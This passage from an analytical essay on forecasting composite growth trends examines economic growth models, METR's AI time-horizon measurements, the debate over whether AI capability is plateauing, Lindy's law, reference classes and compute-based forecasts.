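The dispute affects the expected date of another acceleration more than its probability. Garfinkel thinks that even a forecaster who is certain growth comes in separate modes should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. Laplace's rule gives 75 percent after two jumps in two modes.

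### The slowdown since 1960

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, and output has not accelerated as a single law requires. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth over the last half-century as lagging "very significantly" behind the long-term trend. When Roodman's model predicts each observation from the previous one, the actual figures from 1960 on fall at steadily lower percentiles of the predicted distribution. With data ending in 2000, his median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047.

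Those 19 years also allow a comparison of the models. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Without its random shocks and depreciation, Roodman's curve makes output proportional to

(date of infinity − t)^(−1/B)

The fit to data ending in 2000 gave B = 0.595, which implies that output should have grown by a factor of (31/12)^(1/0.595), or 4.9. Hanson's preferred model implies 2.7, and his four-term sum implies 2.4. De Long's data include an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better products. Roodman left this out, and removing it at a steady rate lowers Hanson's two figures to 2.4 and 2.1. Nearly constant growth therefore gave the best forecast, and the single law gave by far the worst.

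Defenders of the single law have two replies. In a post for Coefficient Giving, Roodman correctly notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, but one could use that argument to dismiss a slowdown of any length. Kremer's reply is more useful because it identifies what changed. His law assumes that better technology leads to more people. In a fuller version of his model, incomes gradually rise, and beyond a certain level richer families have fewer children. Better technology then makes people richer without increasing the population, which ends the feedback that drove the acceleration.

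This also indicates what could restart it. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that if AI could do people's work, output could again buy more workers, in the form of machines, and most growth models would then predict explosive growth. A forecaster can check each step by asking how much work machines can do, whether they add to research, and whether the savings pay for more machines.

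The main advantage of a common cause that covers every segment of a composite trend is that it makes predictions within each segment. Kremer's mechanism can be tested in the farming era, on an isolated island or between 2000 and 2019, and it has failed some of these tests. Growth figures from those years can show that Hanson has the wrong rate for industry, but they cannot test his claim that each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the last. Only another transition can test that claim, and it would leave little time to use the result. In Hanson's illustration, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first has a noticeable effect on growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

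## AI capability across base models and reasoning models

The measured ability of AI models has risen steeply since 2019, and the main source of improvement changed in late 2024. AI capability is therefore a composite trend with one recent transition. Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from this trend in early 2026, and new models provided a test of their projections within months.

Base models and reasoning models are large language models, programs that produce text and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have a model predict the next word in an enormous collection of text and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. The result is called a base model. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, most of the improvement came from making base models larger and training them on more text.

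In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Developers make a reasoning model by using reinforcement learning to train a base model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code that has to pass tests. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the kind of text it wrote on successful tries more likely. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better when they can write more.

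Reasoning training is applied to a base model, whereas a jet engine replaces a propeller. Base models and reasoning training can therefore improve at the same time, and their effects may multiply.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The usual evidence for the trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

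p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. If h is two hours and β is 0.7, the model completes 73 percent of half-hour tasks and 27 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. It also averages very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

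In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since changed the tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, with 73 additions, 15 removals and changes to 53 others, partly because some tasks were confusing or easy to cheat on. METR retested 14 models, including these:

| Model | Released | Horizon on the original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the revised tasks (minutes) |
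|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the tasks added to the pool. METR thinks the new tasks' difficulty is distributed slightly differently, and calls this a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria.

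METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised tasks, so it kept their old results and calls the combined trend "stitched". The trend since 2019 joins results from two sets of tasks, so the measure has segments of its own.

How long people take is also becoming less certain as the tasks get longer. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 revised tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that timing people on long tasks is expensive, since two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

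These uncertainties affect the horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would be too shallow.

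### Fifteen models and a forecast plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single sigmoid, the S-shaped logistic curve, to the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had rejected such curves because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

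A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models had horizons of around 100 minutes in mid-2025, so the fitted ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

Their other model separates the two mechanisms:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

In the model, the base and reasoning components each follow a sigmoid, and the reasoning component is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning component. The model's forecasts nearly match those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, and then level off. Ge and colleagues also tried replacing both sigmoids with exponentials or with splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials).

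They compared the curves by mean squared error, which the last column converts into a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Two components, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two components, both splines | 512 | 23 |
| Two components, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

This ranking is weak evidence about the future. All the errors are in-sample, meaning Ge and colleagues scored each curve on the data used to fit it. The two-component models also have more parameters than METR's curve. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is also unfair because they fitted the single sigmoid by minimizing squared error in minutes, which they also used for scoring, whereas METR minimized error in the logarithm of the horizon.

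In the bottom row, the two-component exponential's error is eight times as large as that of METR's exponential. The two-component exponential becomes METR's if γ₂ is close to zero, so its error could not have been noticeably larger if both fits had minimized the same error.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives the latest models most of the weight. A five-minute error is 3 percent of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon but nearly all of the original GPT-4's. The single sigmoid's three parameters therefore depend mainly on the five models released in 2025. Fits like this also tend to underestimate the ceiling, as Wagenvoort found for other technologies.

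### A product of sigmoids

Ge and colleagues support the plateau with a theorem about technologies that multiply one another. Suppose there are k of them, each following the same sigmoid, with inflection points spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and α is at least 2. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for three periods. Before time zero, f grows like e^(kx). After the last inflection point it stays between a quarter and 1, which is the plateau. In between it is roughly

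exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

They describe this middle period as exponential growth whose base gradually decays. On a logarithmic scale, the approximation is half of an upside-down parabola, and its growth rate, k − x/α, falls steadily to zero.

The exact growth rate shows why. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating gives

growth rate = [1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

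Each bracket starts near 1, passes one half at its technology's inflection point and falls towards zero. No bracket rises, so the growth rate can only fall. With four technologies and a spacing of 4, the growth rate starts near 4, drops to about 3 between the first two inflection points, then to 2 and 1, and finally to zero. The growth of such a product therefore slows from the beginning on a logarithmic scale.

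This fits the data badly because the horizon's measured growth has sped up. On METR's revised tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The theorem also assumes that every technology contributes from the start. Under that assumption, reasoning training would already have been raising performance exponentially when GPT-2 appeared, five years before anyone released a reasoning model.

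The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data does not have this problem, because of the "1 +" in its formula. While reasoning is close to zero, the bracket stays close to 1 and contributes almost no growth. If γ₂ were 30, an invented value, the bracket would grow at 23 percent of the reasoning sigmoid's initial rate when reasoning is at 1 percent of its ceiling. That figure would rise to 68 percent when reasoning is at 10 percent of its ceiling, and fall to 10 percent when reasoning is at 90 percent. Total growth can therefore speed up for a while after a new component arrives. The theorem does not cover the fitted model, which can match data that the theorem's product can't.

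Both models plateau because their list of components is fixed. Suppose instead that a new component arrives every α years and eventually multiplies performance by 1 + γ. Performance then keeps growing, at an average rate of ln(1 + γ)/α, even though each component's contribution levels off. This is the envelope formula ln(r)/T with r = 1 + γ and T = α.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, writing that progress will plateau unless significant breakthroughs happen. They leave others to judge whether to expect one on the scale of reasoning. They present their analysis as an alternative to METR's forecast rather than a refutation of it. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer title, which replaces the question with the statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

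### The models that followed

When the paper came out on 9 February 2026, there was already evidence against the single sigmoid, which had a ceiling of about 200 minutes. In December, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks that Ge and colleagues used, although the 95 percent interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included values below that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, provided stronger evidence, with a horizon of about 12 hours on the revised tasks.

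The two-component model is harder to test because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, it would have reached about five hours by then. The model's reasoning component passes half its ceiling in June 2026, so the final plateau would be about twice those five hours, or somewhat more if base models were still improving, which gives roughly 10 to 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached that range by February 2026, five months before the forecast was due to level off.

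Later results are much less precise. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the revised tasks, because too few tasks were long enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used new, harder tasks in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but notes that most of the human times in this task set are estimates.

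Joining the new readings to the old ones would misleadingly suggest a slowdown. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have turned February's 12 hours into about 70 by November, and a work week is well short of that. The difference could come from the harder tasks or from the uncertain reading for Opus 4.6, so it is weak evidence about the pace of progress. The doubling time of 3.6 months is better evidence, and it suggests that growth had not levelled off.

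The plateau forecast claimed that the known mechanisms would soon reach a ceiling and that no new mechanism would follow them. The later models show that the predicted ceiling was too low. They do not establish that a new mechanism will arrive, because the known ones may have been able to raise capability further than predicted.

Reasoning training could have caused much of the continued growth. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024, but growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer that uses 1 percent of its computing budget for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips, while one that already uses half can at most double it. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same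 rate as in METR's November report, so no slowdown had appeared by then.

Pretraining may also have picked up again. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) discusses OpenAI data in which successive models' text prediction improved faster from about March 2026. gw suggests, without claiming certainty, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the base-model inflection in November 2024 was partly due to a delay at one company, and Sood and Tellis's finding that technologies often stay flat for long periods and then jump would be a better guide than a single S-curve.

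AI may also have started to speed up AI research, much as Kurzweil argued that computers help engineers design better computers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main estimate, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

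This process could act on every later segment, so it could be their common cause. It did not act on the earlier segments, since GPT-2 didn't help the people who built GPT-3. The data since 2019 therefore can't show whether it would keep the trend going through another transition.

The data contain only one transition, and METR defined the time horizon six months after that transition began. Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next transition will also continue the trend.

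### A faster trend after the transition

The change of mechanism seems to have changed the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, tested its predictions on later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. It compared the errors of predictions up to six months ahead. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a period with many releases can look like a period of fast progress, and its main conclusions held in all four.

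On every measure except WeirdML, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the tests could not determine a precise growth rate.

This is a better test than an in-sample fit, but it still used some hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none existed. Epoch AI chose that curve after seeing those models do well. It also warns that the split is not clean, because three things changed within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users applied more computing power to each answer.

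Forecasters who extended the old trend expected too little. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The old trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. A month later, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that this was only slightly above the trend since 2024 and well within the margin of error. It mainly surprised people who were still using the seven-month doubling time.

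But knowing about the new mechanism was not enough to predict the rate either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought there were fairly good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was less than a third of that. The doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, but there was no very large jump. A forecaster would have predicted far too much progress by overestimating the effect of reasoning training in 2025, and far too little by ignoring it in 2026.

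### Gains where a program can check the answer

WeirdML is the exception to the faster trend in Epoch AI's study, and it may indicate what that trend depends on. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that newer models had less of an advantage on WeirdML because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. The evidence is thin because the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in the trend is hard to detect.

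The explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can run code or check a number against a known solution thousands of times an hour, but it can't quickly judge whether a research plan is promising. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have worked hardest and answers are easy to check. METR also chose tasks that a program can score, so its measure covers the kind of task on which reasoning training should work best.

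This is close to Godman's point that selection justifies projecting only the function that was selected for. If training selects for passing automatic tests, a long record of passing them is good evidence that models will pass the next such test, but weaker evidence that they will do well at work that calls for judgment.

METR's November report included some work of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated the best model's designs as borderline, up from a year earlier, when it rated every model's as clearly below the bar.

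Models also do worse on ordinary work than their time horizons would suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. By Faisal's account, this length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

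Horizons of 16 minutes and nine hours could both double every four months, so a gap in level does not by itself show a gap in growth. Naam argues that the gap has been growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the chart predicted. But four months is a short record, and his METR figures are extrapolations from another index.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found some evidence that growth extends beyond software. It estimated time horizons for other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The horizons varied enormously in length, but their trends were similarly exponential. The data were less reliable than METR's own, and most of these tasks also have results that are easy to score, so the estimates don't show that the trend extends to work requiring judgment.

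### Does the vertical scale decide the shape?

Ge and colleagues look for an inflection in the horizon measured in minutes, while Epoch AI looks for acceleration in its logarithm. The choice of scale matters because if the horizon in minutes follows a logistic curve with an inflection in June 2025, its logarithm has no inflection and grows more and more slowly throughout.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available scale can settle such questions. To say that progress is speeding up, one needs a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks benchmark scores may be only ordinal, meaning they can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If so, the same progress would appear as a straight line on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into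 one scale, and as a steep curve in METR's minutes.

Long tasks provide a simple example. Suppose a task consists of n steps and a model gets each step wrong with probability e. It completes the task half the time when

n ≈ 0.693 / e

Cutting the error rate on each step from 1 percent to 0.5 percent doubles the length of task that the model can complete, from 69 steps to 138, even though accuracy per step rises only from 99 to 99.5 percent. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues for this effect, in which small and shrinking gains in accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length.

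METR uses hours because they mean something outside the test. A model that can do a day's work is useful in ways that one limited to ten-minute jobs is not, just as collision energy determines which particles an accelerator can create. But a tenfold increase in human time need not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

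The horizon passed through the easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so some of the growth around the arrival of reasoning models may come from the tasks. Growth since then has been on the harder stretch, and it hasn't slowed. The recent acceleration would therefore look stronger on Fithian's scale than on METR's. But Lewis could also ask whether the units of Fithian's scale are equal, since it comes from a statistical model of which tasks AI systems pass.

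Changing the scale can hide even a plateau. If the horizon h follows a logistic curve with ceiling L, then ln(h/(L − h)) rises in a straight line forever, even though h never passes L.

Changing the scale does not affect the order of the models or the date when a model first completes a particular task. The forecast ceiling of about 200 minutes was wrong on any scale, because later models completed half of the tasks at lengths well above it. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI progress is exponential can still test their views by predicting when a model will first complete specific tasks.

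## How long the AI trend will last: choosing what to compare it with

To predict when a model will first complete a month-long task, a forecaster needs a growth rate and some idea of how long that rate will last. The forecaster can estimate this from how long similar trends have lasted, but AI capability resembles many trends, some of which ended early and some of which are still going.

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose living in Madeira harms the health of nine out of ten English people but improves the health of nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. The first figure suggests that he should stay at home and the second suggests that he should go, even though both can be accurate.

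In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which for Smith would be English tuberculosis patients in Madeira. If too few of them have been recorded, his doctor must choose between two broader classes that give different answers. An even narrower class wouldn't help, because nobody else shares Smith's exact combination of age, lungs and habits. Forecasting AI raises the same problem. AI is an information technology, its trend has crossed one transition, and its field has a history of disappointments. Each description places it in a different class of past cases, but AI may be the only trend that fits all three.

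Philosophers have usually treated this as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that rival accounts of probability have the same problem. A subjectivist defines probability as a person's degree of belief, which needs no class. But a subjectivist who thinks beliefs should follow observed frequencies has to say which frequencies, and one who doesn't think so can't explain why anybody should act on the resulting numbers. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Smith has one chance of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his "real" chance. Hájek concedes that Smith's doctor still has to decide which chance to use.

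Choosing what to compare a case with is less of a problem for people who make many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its predicted risks matched the actual rates for smokers, for old people and for old smokers, and correct them where they didn't. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way but cannot solve it for an individual case. A forecaster of AI capability has only one trend to predict, so cannot make these checks.

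### About as long again

In a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers a rule that seems to avoid the need to choose a comparison, because it uses only the trend's age. People often respond to AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually levels off. He agrees, but points out that this is no reason to expect the AI trend to level off now. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to steady, and energy forecasters kept predicting that yearly additions of solar power would stop growing, but both trends continued for years. His third example is the forecast that METR's time horizons would plateau.

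Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often people predict a plateau too early. The airspeed record, which he also discusses, would fit just as well in a collection of cases where people predicted a plateau too late.

He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what produces a trend, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For anyone who lacks that understanding, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which is to expect a process to continue for about as long as it already has. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after Lindy's, a delicatessen that featured in a 1964 article about the careers of comedians. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

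s / (t + s)

Alexander explains the idea with geysers. Suppose a visitor learns that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago. By the formula, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or 86 percent. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. The formula holds if the visitor arrives at a random moment between eruptions, so that the fraction f of the wait that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed, the whole wait is t/f. It ends within the next s years if f is greater than t/(t + s), which happens with probability s/(t + s).

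The philosopher Toby Ord derives the same formula without the random visitor in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). He assumes that a thing has the same unknown risk of ending every year, and starts by treating every value of that risk from zero up to some maximum as equally likely. Each year of survival makes the high values less likely, so the estimated risk falls even though the actual risk stays the same. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the odds for the next transition in computing, is the same calculation in discrete steps instead of continuous time.

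"About as long again" is the median remaining lifetime. By the formula, a seven-year-old trend has a 1/2 chance of lasting at least another 7 years, a 1/4 chance of lasting at least another 21 and a 1/8 chance of lasting at least another 49. These chances fall so slowly that the mean is infinite. Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, and Mandelbrot also stated the law in terms of the average, but Ord shows that the mean and the median cannot both equal the age. For the mean to equal it, the chance that a trend of age t survives s more years must be (t/(t + s))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40 percent chance of ending within two years. Under the median version, the chance is 22 percent, the figure Alexander gives.

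### When did the trend begin?

Alexander counts from 2019, a date he calls somewhat arbitrary. Other starting points are at least as reasonable. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the growth of deep learning. Anyone who regards AI as the latest product of cheaper computing could start in 1945. Here is the same formula on the same day, in May 2026:

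| Assumed start | What began then | Age (years) | Chance of ending within two years | Even odds of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Electronic computing | 81 | 2.4% | 2107 |
| 2012 | Deep learning | 14 | 12.5% | 2040 |
| 2019 | Large language models, from GPT-2 | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| September 2024 | Reasoning models | 1.7 | 54% | early 2028 |

The choice of start date for the trend can change a forecast substantially. A thousandfold rise in the time horizon takes ten doublings, or about 3.6 years at METR's doubling time of 131 days. The chance that the trend lasts another 3.6 years is 66 percent counting from 2019, but 32 percent counting from September 2024.

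To choose a row, a forecaster has to decide whether a new mechanism began a new trend. If reasoning training is one more way of improving the same models, the trend started in 2019 or earlier and has already survived a transition. If reasoning models follow a separate trend, that trend is young and no one has yet seen it survive a transition. Lindy's law therefore does require a reference class, because the start date depends on which earlier progress belongs to the same trend.

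Alexander also gives a slightly different version of the rule, in which the time until a trend next changes shape should be about the time since it last did. The last change came with reasoning models in late 2024, so under this version the chance of another change within two years was 54 percent rather than 22. But the 2024 change was an acceleration, and the formula does not indicate whether the next one will be an acceleration or a slowdown. It makes sense to use 54 percent for a change of pace in either direction and 22 percent for an end to rapid progress, as long as the two figures are kept separate.

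The Lindy formula's estimate of risk also assumes that the forecaster arrives at a random moment and knows little about how long such things last. A wedding guest who applied it an hour after the vows would give the marriage a 50 percent chance of ending within the next hour. The formula doesn't suit the guest, who knows more than that about marriages and arrived at the start of this one. Ord notes that the Lindy estimate becomes less accurate than other methods as forecasters learn more about how such things end. In 1965, when the speed record for crewed vehicles had been rising for 62 years, the formula gave a 6 percent chance that the rise would end within four years, as it did. One such case doesn't refute the Lindy formula, which allowed for that outcome, but anyone who knew the rocket formula had good reason to put the chance higher.

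Ord finds that the effect holds under some kinds of ageing. If the risk of ending rises in proportion to age, but nobody knows how steeply, the squared formula applies and gives 40 percent. If the risk rises exponentially, as people's risk of death does in later life, the effect disappears. This is a serious worry for AI, because a trend that needs exponentially growing budgets also uses up the room below its limits exponentially.

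Even so, the rule is a useful default. It needs only one number, so a forecaster has few ways to adjust it towards a preferred answer. For a trend that began in 2019, the default chance of ending within a year was one in eight. Anyone who thinks the chance was much higher, or who expects the trend to continue for decades, should be able to say what would cause that.

### Four sets of past trends

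Comparing the AI trend with a class of past trends uses more evidence than considering its age alone. The broadest class is all technologies, and Farmer and Lafond's original collection is the closest thing to a sample of that class. In the collection, 80 percent of the technologies improved significantly. But it contains almost no transitions, and it includes trends, such as the price of polystyrene, that have little in common with the ability of a language model.

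A forecaster who thinks transitions matter most could compare AI with envelopes that have crossed several of them. The energy record for accelerators grew steadily for about 60 years before it slowed, the speed record for crewed vehicles rose for 66 years, and computing power per dollar has grown quickly for 81 years. The AI trend looks very young by comparison. But these trends qualify for the comparison only because they survived several transitions, and AI has survived one. A fair comparison would include every trend that crossed one transition within its first seven years, including forgotten ones, but no one has compiled that list.

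Information technologies are a more natural comparison, since AI runs on computers and may share the cycle of falling costs and growing use that Albright credits for the steady progress of information technologies. But this comparison doesn't account for how fast AI is improving. METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, or grows about sevenfold a year, which is far faster than any of Koh and Magee's six series, and fast trends are harder to forecast. AI capability is also harder to measure than bits or calculations.

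Comparing the AI trend with earlier AI methods gives the most pessimistic forecast. Early neural networks went out of favour around 1970. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists, then largely lost interest because the rules were expensive to maintain and failed outside a narrow field. These cases show a real danger, that a method may do well on the problems researchers try first and badly on the rest. But those methods left no long record of measured progress to compare with METR's. The stalls also did not always last. Neural networks returned once researchers had more computing power and data, and chess programs improved for decades, first through faster search and later through neural networks.

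Someone who compares the AI trend with information technologies rather than with earlier AI assumes that progress depends more on cheap computing than on the limits of any one method. In Norton's terms, the choice of comparison class needs a material postulate, and the best way to get one is from evidence about what drives AI progress.

### Forecasting the components

The alternative is to forecast the inputs separately and combine them. Suppose a company uses four times as much computing power each year to train its models, and better algorithms let it get three times as much out of each unit. Its effective compute, which measures both together, grows twelvefold a year:

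4 × 3 = 12

If budgets then tighten and computing grows by only 30 percent a year, effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, which is 55 percent of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon keeps pace with effective compute, its doubling time lengthens from 131 days to about 240. A forecaster who sees the budget limit coming can predict this slowdown years before it appears on a chart, which neither Lindy's law nor a reference class allows.

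The best-known example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a research group that in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The model starts with METR's time horizons and adjusts them for influences that a straight extrapolation misses. Growth in computing and staff may slow, which would slow the trend. The trend may speed up if AI helps with research or if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The model simulates when AI could replace a company's programmers, when it could match the best researchers in "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and how fast it could then improve itself without human researchers. Some of the parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

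Forecasters understand spending and chips best. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so forecasters can already see much of the next few years' supply. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) single out hardware economics, investment and scaling laws as inputs with real predictive value. Scaling laws are the regular relations between the computing used in training and the errors a model makes.

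The size of the world economy also limits spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, which would be a thousandfold in five years. The AI Futures Project estimated in late 2025 that the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate they would earn $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031, roughly the output of the world economy. Revenue growth therefore has to slow by about then unless the economy grows enormously faster, and spending cannot grow faster than revenue for long.

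It is much less clear when the AI trend will slow, because spending depends on decisions, as it did for the Superconducting Super Collider. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously have a very good record of predicting AI capability but a worse record on politics, which increasingly shapes what happens to AI.

Progress in chips seems to come from a single mechanism only over a few years. Over decades, the trend in computing power per dollar combines several mechanisms, and forecasters who relied on it alone got very different dates for human-level AI. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, while Kurzweil was predicting the late 2020s. Even recent growth rates depend on what is measured. By Epoch AI's count, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year,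 while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

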